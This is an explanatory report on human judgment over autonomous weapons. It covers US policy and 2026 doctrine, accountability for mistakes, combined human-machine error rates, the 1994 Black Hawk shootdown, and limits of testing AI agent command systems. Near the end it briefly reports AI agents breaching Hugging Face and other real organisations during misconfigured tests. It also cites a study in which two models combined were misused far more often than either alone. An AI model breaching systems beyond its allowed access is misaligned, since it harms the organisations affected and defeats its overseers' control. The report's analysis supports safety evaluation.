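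The commander's original judgment quickly goes out of date. A tank driving at 20 miles an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 9 square miles after 5 minutes, and about 140 square miles after 20. A swarm searching the larger area will probably come across vehicles that the commander never considered. Permission to attack that expired five minutes after the last sighting would reduce the problem, but the swarm might then have to return without attacking.

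A commander may also foresee a kind of event without knowing when it will happen. Anyone who plans an attack on infantry knows that some of them may surrender. The commander can write a rule against firing on soldiers who surrender, but the rule protects them only if the machine can recognise a surrender. If it can't, either a person has to check for surrender before each attack or the machine shouldn't be deployed.

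Horowitz and Ramos reach different conclusions, but both think autonomous weapons are most plausible in uncluttered places such as the open sea or high altitude, and that ground combat is the most difficult setting. Horowitz says an autonomous tank would probably need close human oversight and a narrow mission unless AI advances substantially. Ramos thinks more data and computing power will not solve the problem, because it is one of judgment. Neither gives test results that would settle the question.

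Sensors also can't tell targets apart in the sky as easily as Ramos says. Patriot's computer misclassified a descending Tornado jet as a missile in the kind of setting he calls structured and predictable. Automatic fire suits an empty sky mainly because nobody else is in it, and a commander has to know that the sky is still empty when the weapon fires.

A decision made early can also be careless. Advocates of meaningful human control ask whether the operator had the time, the information and a real chance to refuse. The same questions should apply to the commander. Moving the decision up the chain gains very little if the commander signs a standard permission in a minute, without knowing how often the software mistakes a bus for a truck.

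### What the US directive requires

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear, and Horowitz says his office left it out on purpose. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

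The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can still override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

Many autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews in addition to the usual tests, one before formal development and one before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon in both reviews. The under secretary for research must also approve it in the first, and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area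 the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. The fictional ambulance would fail an equivalent test because it went ahead when it could not get an answer.

In the second review, officials also check for evidence that trained operators can exercise judgment with the actual controls, and for a plan to monitor changes in the data, the operating environment and the way units use the weapon. A new version needs another review if its algorithms, targets or intended operating environment differ substantially from those officials approved. Horowitz calls the process a simple checklist of existing rules. The process does not ban any type of weapon or restrict research or prototypes.

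Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against urgent or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and an operator can stop them;
- similar weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

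The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Horowitz says the exemption for defensive weapons covers Phalanx, and a Patriot battery protecting an airfield appears to qualify too. These weapons still need ordinary testing, but the loss of two friendly aircraft in 2003 suggests that a defensive purpose is not a good reason for less scrutiny.

The directive's largest gap for command systems is its scope, which does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon. It covers software inside a weapon that finds or prioritises targets, but not a separate planning tool in a headquarters. Senior officials might therefore examine a drone's software in detail without reviewing the AI agents that proposed its targets. Just Security notes that it is unclear where such agents fit in the Pentagon's definitions.

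### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how the US armed forces choose what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News saw it and reported on its contents in an article carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

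That chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it, and the official did not explain which decisions are critical.

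More automation could also help people make better-informed decisions. Bloomberg reported that several targeting experts hoped software would compare proposed targets with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. The new doctrine also includes more on preventing civilian harm. It was approved weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. It is unclear whether the doctrine reflects lessons from that war.

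On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, asked how the Pentagon would prevent a hurried revision from cutting tests or human judgment. He warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system into harming an ally so that the ally would close its bases to US forces.

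The deadline passed on September 3, and no updated directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until it releases a new version, the 2023 text is the best public guide to US policy.

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to propose a commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command partly working by October 1.

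The plan may still change. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says the president can create it under existing law, although its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. A Senate bill would authorise a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* (2026) describes support in Congress as weak. If the plan goes ahead, one command could choose and prepare the machines that another sends into battle.

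Suppliers may also set their own limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough and that people should make the final decision to use force. The dispute was partly about whether a supplier or the armed forces should decide where human judgment is necessary.

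### The UN talks and Britain's position

No treaty settles the question. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries must all agree to any decision. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the convention's expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase does not say whether a commander's earlier judgment is enough, so countries on both sides of that question could accept it.

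The convention's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Nearly 100 countries wanted legally binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding agreement, and the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding one. The conference kept the two-year period but dropped the word "negotiate". Its mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028 that may be voluntary, according to Banner and Backbone, which draws on reports by The Guardian and several news agencies.

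The Guardian listed Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but NPR had counted France and Germany at the start of the conference among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. A preference for voluntary rules does not show how much human judgment a government thinks is necessary, because a country could require human approval for every strike by its own forces and still oppose a treaty.

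### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose an armed drone destroys an ambulance. The division headquarters that set the area and the permitted targets may have followed the rules. So may the programme office elsewhere that configured the recognition software, and the operator, who was watching twelve drones and had ten seconds to object.

Militaries usually hold the commander responsible. The 2026 targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tools they use, and for following the law of war. Horowitz likewise holds the commander who authorised the mission accountable. Hepworth and colleagues argue that responsibility can't disappear because there is always a chain of human decisions behind a weapon. But the existence of that chain doesn't establish who in it should be held responsible. Holding the whole unit accountable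 could make this harder to determine, and Human Rights Watch has warned that autonomous weapons could leave gaps in accountability.

The presidential memorandum does little to fill such gaps. One clause makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but it concerns the civil liberties and privacy of Americans, not mistaken attacks in war. Directive 3000.09 is more useful because it assigns different duties to different people.

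| What went wrong | Who had the duty under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| The design left no room for appropriate human judgment | The military service that developed the weapon, and the officials who approved it if it needed senior review |
| Operators did not understand the weapon's limits | The service, which must train them and certify their training |
| New software or surroundings made earlier tests unreliable | The service and the Pentagon's testing officials, who must arrange monitoring |
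| A unit used the weapon outside its approved purpose | The combatant commander |
| Someone authorised, directed or operated the weapon carelessly | That person |

These duties don't settle who is responsible when everyone has met the minimum standard and the system still fails. The fairest approach is to ask what each level could have known and changed. In the ambulance case, the division should answer for a search area that was too wide, and the programme office for recognition errors that it knew about or should have found. Whoever gave one operator twelve drones and ten seconds should answer for making refusal impractical. The operator should answer for ignoring a clear warning, but not for failing to see something the display didn't show.

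Investigators may focus on the last person who could have stopped the weapon, as the army board did with the battalion officer after the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. Punishing only that officer would have left the next crew with the same software, training and displays.

In the tank example, Just Security notes that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be legally responsible if the swarm later broke the laws of war. A record made at the time would at least help investigators, since it could show who set each limit, when that person last saw the target, which software version was running, and what the operator could see.

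A commander who is accountable for everything also needs the power to ask questions beforehand, see the test results and refuse the weapon. Some evidence suggests that the answers may not be available. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials in charge of ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. The survey covered only a few of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some were at an early stage. Unless someone monitors a system, a commander who authorises it a year later will not know whether the test results still apply.

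## How can the reliability of people and machines together be estimated?

A commander responsible for an automated weapon needs to know how often it will go wrong with people supervising it. That requires a figure for the combined system, meaning all the people, machines, procedures and communication links that carry out the task together. Testing the software or the crew alone can't provide this figure.

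### Why multiplying the two error rates is misleading

Suppose software that labels aircraft mistakes 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 for an enemy, and a crew working without the labels mistakes 1 in 10. If the crew fires only when it agrees with a "hostile" label, multiplying the two rates predicts that it will fire on 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000. This prediction is correct only if the crew also mistakes 1 in 10 of the friendly aircraft that the software has labeled hostile.

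That calculation assumes that the aircraft the software gets wrong are no harder for the crew than any others. The correct formula uses the crew's performance on exactly those aircraft:

Rate of errors that get through = rate of machine errors × share of those errors that the person misses

If the crew and the software rely on the same data, shown on the same display, the crew may miss 70% of the software's errors instead of 10%. The crew would then fire on 7 friendly aircraft in 10,000. Nobody can tell from the two average rates alone whether the true figure is 0, 1, 7 or even 10 in 10,000.

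Errors can also coincide when the crew and the software work separately. Suppose 10% of friendly aircraft are hard to identify, perhaps because they are off their planned route. The software mislabels 1% of these and none of the others. The crew misjudges 70% of the hard aircraft and about 3% of the rest. The software's average error rate is still 1 in 1,000 and the crew's is still 10%, but all the software's errors involve the aircraft the crew misjudges most often, so the crew again fails to catch the software's error for 7 in 10,000 friendly aircraft.

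Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express this with an extra term:

Joint failure rate = machine's average failure rate × person's average failure rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person. In the example it is 6 in 10,000, six times the product of the two averages. It is negative when each does well on the cases that are hard for the other. A machine with mediocre average performance can therefore be valuable if it does well on the few cases that people usually get wrong.

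### Where a better machine helps

Strigini and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a specialist to examine. Their calculations cover only patients who have cancer, so a failure is a cancer that the specialist misses. The specialist was supposed to study the X-ray alone before looking at the marks, but the researchers doubted that people would always work this way. They therefore used a formula that allows the machine's output to influence the person:

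Failure rate = (share of cases the machine gets right × person's failure rate on them) + (share it gets wrong × person's failure rate on them)

They illustrated it with invented figures of a realistic size.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Machine fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Specialist misses a cancer the machine marked | 14% | 40% |
| Specialist misses a cancer the machine did not mark | 18% | 90% |
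| Specialist misses the cancer, overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

If 10% of cases are difficult, the specialist misses 18.9% of all cancers. Making the machine ten times as reliable on the other 90% reduces that only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cases reduces it to 17.1%, because the specialist depends on the machine's marks in those cases. Even with a perfect machine, the specialist would miss 16.6%, since specialists also miss cancers that the machine has marked. An army should therefore be wary of a supplier who promises a tenth as many software errors, because the combined system may hardly improve.

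The mix of cases also affects the result. In a trial where 20% of cases were difficult, the same specialists with the same machine would miss 23.5%. Evaluators can correct for a different mix by measuring each type of case separately and reweighting the results. Changes in behaviour are harder to correct for. For example, people may check more carefully in a trial full of errors than they would in service.

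When people miss many of the cases that the machine gets wrong, the machine may have misled them, or both may have failed because the cases were hard. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues warn in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that the term "over-reliance" can hide such differences and lead to training that treats the wrong cause. To separate the two explanations, evaluators could give similar crews the same cases with a correct label, a wrong label and no label.

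### When people overrule a correct machine

So far, the crew in the aircraft example has fired only at aircraft that the software labelled hostile. If the crew can also fire at aircraft labelled friendly, it can make a second kind of mistake. Suppose the crew wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 correct "friendly" labels and fires. That adds about 10 mistaken attacks per 10,000 friendly aircraft to the 7 from missed software errors, for a total of 17, compared with 10 for the software alone.

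The crew catches 3 of the software's errors in every 10,000 aircraft, so the crew improves the result only if it wrongly rejects fewer than about 3 correct labels in 10,000. This is a demanding standard for tired people under attack. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, fired on an airliner although their ship's system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

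A commander could let the crew hold fire when the software advises firing, but require a higher headquarters to approve firing when the software advises against it. This would protect friendly aircraft without removing the crew's veto. But the crew might also veto firing at a real missile, so evaluators need a separate estimate of how often the crew rejects correct warnings. A single accuracy figure would hide these errors, because friendly flights can outnumber missiles by thousands to one.

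### Why second and third approvals may add little

The formula extends to several echelons with one factor for each level. The battalion sees only the errors that the crew has accepted, and the brigade sees only those that both have accepted, so the errors that reach the higher levels are likely to be the most convincing. If the crew misses 70% of the software's errors, the battalion misses 90% of those it receives, and the brigade misses 95% of those it receives, then about 60% of the software's errors pass all three levels (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95).

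| Levels that must approve | Errors that get through if every check is independent and misses 10% | Errors that get through if each level sees the same summary |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 1 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 |
| Crew and battalion | 1 in 100,000 | 6.3 in 10,000 |
| Crew, battalion and brigade | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 in 10,000 |

The two extra approvals prevent only one error in every 10,000 cases, and each takes time. They could also let more errors through. If the crew checks less carefully because it expects the battalion to check again, and its miss rate rises from 70% to 90%, the three approvals together let through 7.7 errors in 10,000, compared with 7 for one careful approval.

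Officers at higher levels also have reasons to trust a crew's approval, because the crew is closer to the event and has presumably looked at it for longer. That trust is sensible if the crew has examined the evidence, but if the crew merely accepted the software's label, the officers are unknowingly trusting the software.

An extra level of approval catches many more errors if it brings different evidence. If the battalion had an independent flight schedule and caught half the errors that the crew missed, the rate would fall from 7 in 10,000 to 3.5. That one check would lower the rate more than both extra approvals in the table together. Each officer could therefore record on the approval form what they checked that the level below could not.

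### What failure-free tests prove

A run of tests without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit. If a system fails in a share *p* of trials, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/*n*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three and describe it as very accurate for large numbers of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

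| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A system that fails once in 1,000 cases would still complete 300 trials without a failure about 74% of the time. To support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one occurs. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the earlier trials are weaker evidence, because the change may have introduced another fault.

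At 10 minutes each, 30,000 trials with one crew and its machine would take 5,000 hours, or 625 eight-hour days. The crew would learn and tire along the way, so the trials would not be independent, and the result would describe one unusually experienced crew. Evaluators would need to test many crews on realistic watches, including the quiet hours.

Planting errors is more efficient. Engineers can run the software alone on a very large number of cases to measure how often it errs, and evaluators can plant errors in crews' trials to measure how many the crews miss. If crews miss 140 out of 200 planted errors, their miss rate is probably between 63% and 76%. With an error planted in one trial out of ten, 200 errors would require 2,000 trials, or about 333 hours. The evaluators can then multiply the software's error rate by the crews' miss rate to estimate how often an error gets past both. This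 is valid only if the planted errors resemble the software's real ones, and even one error in ten trials is far more than crews would meet in service.

The trials must also represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody can yet calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. This is a particular problem in war, because the enemy tries to create situations that the testers left out.

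Their paper also shows how slowly reliability improves during testing. Engineers recorded each failure of a command and control system, and a statistical model estimated the average time to the next one. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing first reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less and less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

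Some requirements are therefore far beyond what testing can confirm. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the Rule of Three, showing this from testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers allow far more simulated testing, but confidence then depends more on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also deny having set one numerical limit for all systems, since how much anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence.

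Some practitioners oppose attaching probabilities to design faults because they think it wastes money and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a probability can show how little anyone knows, which is useful to whoever has to accept the risk. That is a good reason to report the number of trials along with the failure rate, since "no failures in 300 trials" is much harder to misread than "99% reliable".

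### Treating safety as a control problem

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for dangerous situations. Traditional methods often look for parts that could break and trace the consequences. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It explains accidents as failures of control, in which the people and machines responsible for keeping a system within safe limits fail to do so. This can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

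STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this idea before an accident. As *An STPA Primer* (2013) describes it, analysts first name the accidents they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. Next, they list unsafe control actions. An order can be unsafe if nobody gives it when it is needed, if someone gives it when it is dangerous, or if it comes at the wrong time, ends too early or continues too long. Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe action, such as missing feedback or a false belief about the situation.

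Ordering a Patriot battery to "bring the launchers to ready" is safe in one mode but can start an attack in another, as it did before the F/A-18 was lost in 2003. An analyst who listed that order would ask how the officer giving it knows which mode the battery is in.

### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying officers from several allied countries, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. All the aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone.

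In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey used STAMP to examine the accident at each level of command. The main safety constraint was that nobody should fire at a friendly aircraft, and several levels shared responsibility for it.

| Level | Who | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Whole operation | Task force commander | Coordinate Army helicopters with Air Force fighters |
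| Air headquarters | Director of operations and a mission director | Issue the flight rules and daily schedule, and oversee the day's flights |
| AWACS radar aircraft | Airborne command element, an officer | Make pilots follow the rules, and stop an attack if necessary |
| AWACS radar aircraft | Controllers | Track aircraft and tell pilots who is nearby |
| Fighters | Two F-15 pilots | Identify an aircraft before firing |

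The helicopters had their own Army headquarters, and the Army and Air Force chains of command met only near the top.

The F-15s were supposed to be the first aircraft in the zone that day, and everything the pilots had heard indicated that no friendly helicopters were there. The Army had an exception that let its helicopters enter earlier, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots. When they found two slow aircraft on radar, they queried them electronically but got no reliable friendly reply. The helicopters were using the wrong code for the zone, although a later Air Force analysis found that some of the queries should have worked anyway.

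Each pilot then made one fast pass to look. The leader told investigators he looked for three to four seconds, and his wingman for two to three. Their training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground and without extra fuel tanks. These two carried tanks under stubby wings, which made them resemble Iraq's Russian-built Hind helicopters. The leader asked the wingman to confirm that they were Hinds. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning he saw two helicopters, but the leader took it as confirmation.

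The rules also required the pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to the command element, but they did not. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by US congressional investigators, reports that commanders suspected a rivalry between these pilots and F-16 pilots. Two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later and might have taken the credit for shooting down an enemy. The helicopters were no threat to the fighters, and the mission director said the fighters had time to leave, refuel and come back.

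The controllers aboard the AWACS should have given the warning. One of them knew about the helicopters but thought they were still near the edge of the zone. The helicopters had told him they were bound for "Lima", and he did not look up which town that meant. He also had not transferred them to the controller responsible for aircraft inside the zone. AWACS crews usually skipped that step because the helicopters rarely flew far into the zone, and skipping it had worked until then.

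The helicopters' symbol disappeared from the radar screens when mountains blocked their signals. An officer put an arrow on a colleague's screen to ask about the symbol, but the colleague did not respond and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. Friendly signals later returned, and the AWACS received them without interruption for about two minutes. The controllers still did not warn the F-15 pilots, who had twice reported their unknown contacts.

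The crew was working together for the first time. Experienced staff were aboard to help, but one was taking a break in the galley and another was napping. The person serving as the command element was on the loop, with full authority to stop the attack. He heard about the interception but expected the pilots to ask for guidance before firing, and he was surprised by how quickly they acted. He had no chance to intervene because he had misjudged how much time was left.

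The daily schedule gave only "as required" for the helicopters' flight times, but the task force commander believed that every squadron received more detail. He flew with an F-16 squadron and had seen the helicopters' flights in its briefings. That squadron's leader had obtained the information on his own initiative, and the F-15 squadron did not have it. The commander had also flown on the helicopters, and the AWACS had seemed to him to be tracking them properly.

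The commander had real experience, but only of the parts of the operation that worked. Years earlier, a reorganisation had removed the post that coordinated the Army and Air Force headquarters, and nobody had replaced it. Formal checks might have shown him what the F-15 pilots and controllers were missing.

An Air Force task force concluded that two individual failures contributed to the shootdown: the AWACS crew did not give the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots misidentified their target. Leveson and colleagues accept that people made serious mistakes, but they also explain why so many safeguards failed together. The pilots' expectations, the incomplete schedule and the skipped transfer all obscured the same fact. Five safeguards that each missed 10% of errors independently would all fail in 1 case in 100,000, but these safeguards were not independent.

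The first corrections restored much of the missing information. The daily schedule now included the helicopters' flight times, the helicopters received radios that could reach the fighters, and crews painted white stripes on the rotor blades.

STAMP has limits as evidence. An official told GAO that the shootdown involved more than 130 separate mistakes, and hindsight makes it much easier to see which ones mattered. The method also doesn't give a failure rate, so analysts can end up with a long list of dangers and no way to rank them. It is most useful for deciding what to measure. For example, if analysts found that helicopters could enter the area before the fighters did, they could include an unannounced friendly helicopter in 50 exercises and count how often the pilots fired.

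### Are such accidents inevitable?

Before the shootdown, Operation Provide Comfort had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. By the Rule of Three, that record could not rule out a rate as high as three major accidents per 50,000 hours. Few of those hours can have tested the combination that mattered in the shootdown, helicopters flying deep into the zone while a new AWACS crew was on duty.

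In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways operators can't foresee. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem because they add complexity. Perrow also argued that managers of these systems face conflicting demands, because tight coupling calls for central control and strict procedures, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise.

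Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to do better than this theory predicts, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how carrier crews trained constantly, checked each other's work, and let authority shift to whoever had the relevant knowledge. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations if they saw a danger. In northern Iraq, by contrast, the officer with the authority to stop the attack waited for the pilots to call him.

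Both views are hard to disprove. Supporters of the Berkeley research can respond to an accident by saying that the organisation was not highly reliable after all, and supporters of Perrow can attribute years without one to luck. Scott Sagan tried to get around this problem in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by looking for near misses in the history of US nuclear weapons. He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the nuclear forces were strictly disciplined and well funded, and there had been no accidental nuclear war.

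Sagan found more danger than the safety record suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis, the military assigned a radar station in New Jersey to watch Cuba as an extra safeguard. On October 28, 1962, the station reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. In 1968, a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near an early-warning station at Thule, Greenland. The bomber had been circling there so that its crew could tell headquarters whether a loss of contact with the station meant an attack. If the bomber had hit the station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once.

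Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. In his examples, added safeguards created new ways to fail, and organisations often hid or explained away near misses instead of learning from them. La Porte and Rochlin objected to testing the theories against each other, because they had set out to describe how certain organisations worked and had not claimed that those organisations would never have accidents.

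The near misses also partly support the Berkeley view, because people caught the errors. In November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack after test data got into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, and these showed nothing. The check worked because its evidence did not pass through the faulty display.

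The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't show which theory is right. Washington and Moscow have both had nuclear weapons for about 77 years. Even if each year were an independent trial, that record would be consistent with a risk of nearly 4% a year, by the Rule of Three. Near misses are more common, so they provide more information. A week before the Black Hawk shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off another interception. Six months before the shootdown, according to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, the helicopter pilots had complained that friendly fighters kept locking their radars onto them.

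## What can tests establish about command systems built from AI agents?

A measured failure rate describes the system that evaluators tested. For a missile battery, the tested system is usually close to the one soldiers later use, at least until the next software version. A system built from AI agents can pick new sources of information, remember past missions and hand work to other agents, so it may behave differently by the time a headquarters relies on it in a war. Tests are still worth running, but they support narrower claims than military announcements tend to make.

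### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that links test evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For example, a brigade might want an AI agent to propose routes for supply convoys. The claim might be that no more than 1 route in 100 will come within range of enemy artillery. The evidence might be 300 test routes that all stayed out of range, which is just enough to support that claim at 95% confidence. The argument might be that these results apply to real convoys because, for instance, the tests used the same software and maps and included an enemy that moved its guns.

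Now suppose the agent began every test with an empty memory. After three weeks in the field, it has stored a note that the northern road is safe, and it keeps choosing that road even after the enemy has brought up artillery. The 300 results are still correct and the claim is still the right one to make, but the argument fails because the agent in the field no longer matches the one tested. Richard and colleagues consider this the main weakness in current testing of military AI agents. A programme can complete every required test without establishing how its system will behave in service.

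They also separate testing from the decision it informs. Testers gather data and evaluators judge it against stated criteria. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, then weighs the results against military need, cost and schedule, and decides whether to field the system.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test and found eight, which they grouped under specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability.

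Specifiability means that testers can describe in advance what the system may do, what information it will receive and what it will connect to. Nobody can test every case, so testers sort cases into classes and try one from each. This is risky when an agent can invent its own actions. In one of the review's scenarios, a system proposes moving a maintenance unit to a different support area. It also proposes moving the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" and checks only the first will miss the danger in the second.

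The agent may also choose which information to collect. If it queries different radars in bad weather than in good, testers can't easily tell whether a worse result came from the weather or from the choice of radars. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

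A system is stable if it behaves consistently in repeated trials, its objective stays fixed, and old results remain valid until someone declares a change. Each step in an agent's plan depends on the one before, so two staffs who give it the same problem may receive different plans even if neither makes a mistake. A rule that requires new tests after each software release would also miss changes that come from an agent's memory. If all 300 convoy trials had shared one memory, a single wrong entry could have affected every later trial, and the results would be weaker evidence than 300 independent trials.

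Composability means that tests of a system's parts reliably predict how the whole will behave. The supply and strike plans that put the same forces in two places on Tuesday would each have passed a separate test. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) on two AI models that each complied with less than 3% of attempts to misuse them. An attacker who used the two models together succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not a command system, but it shows that two models together can be much less safe than either alone.

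Testing the whole system together can give results that are hard to interpret. According to the review, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. A headquarters that compared two such designs in a few trials might choose the one that did better only by chance.

Supervisability is the degree to which a person can understand, predict and correct the system in the time available. The review's example is a system that proposes new tasks for units whenever their status changes. The number of proposals an officer has to review then depends on how fast the software produces them, regardless of staff size. The officer has the least time for each proposal during the heaviest fighting. Approval rates don't show whether the officer is coping, because they rise both when the system improves and when approval becomes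 a habit.

The review has considerable limits. Its sources are public and Western, so classified programmes or informal practice on test ranges may already have closed some of the gaps. Richard and colleagues chose their interviewees through personal contacts and inferred the problems without running an experiment. They named supervisability but did not assess it, because that would require studies of people, which their material did not include. The review is good evidence that the published case for such systems is weak, but it cannot show that any particular system is unsafe.

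### Claims that tests might support

Richard and colleagues propose replacing the general claim that a system is safe with ten narrower claims that evidence might support as test methods mature. These cover specifiability, stability and composability.

Tests can establish that the system works within a bounded mission. Developers of self-driving cars already state the weather, roads and speeds they designed a vehicle for, then sample their tests from those conditions. The brigade could likewise approve its agent only for convoys of up to 20 trucks, in one district, using three named data sources. The comparison with cars is imperfect because an enemy will try to push the agent outside the conditions its testers chose.

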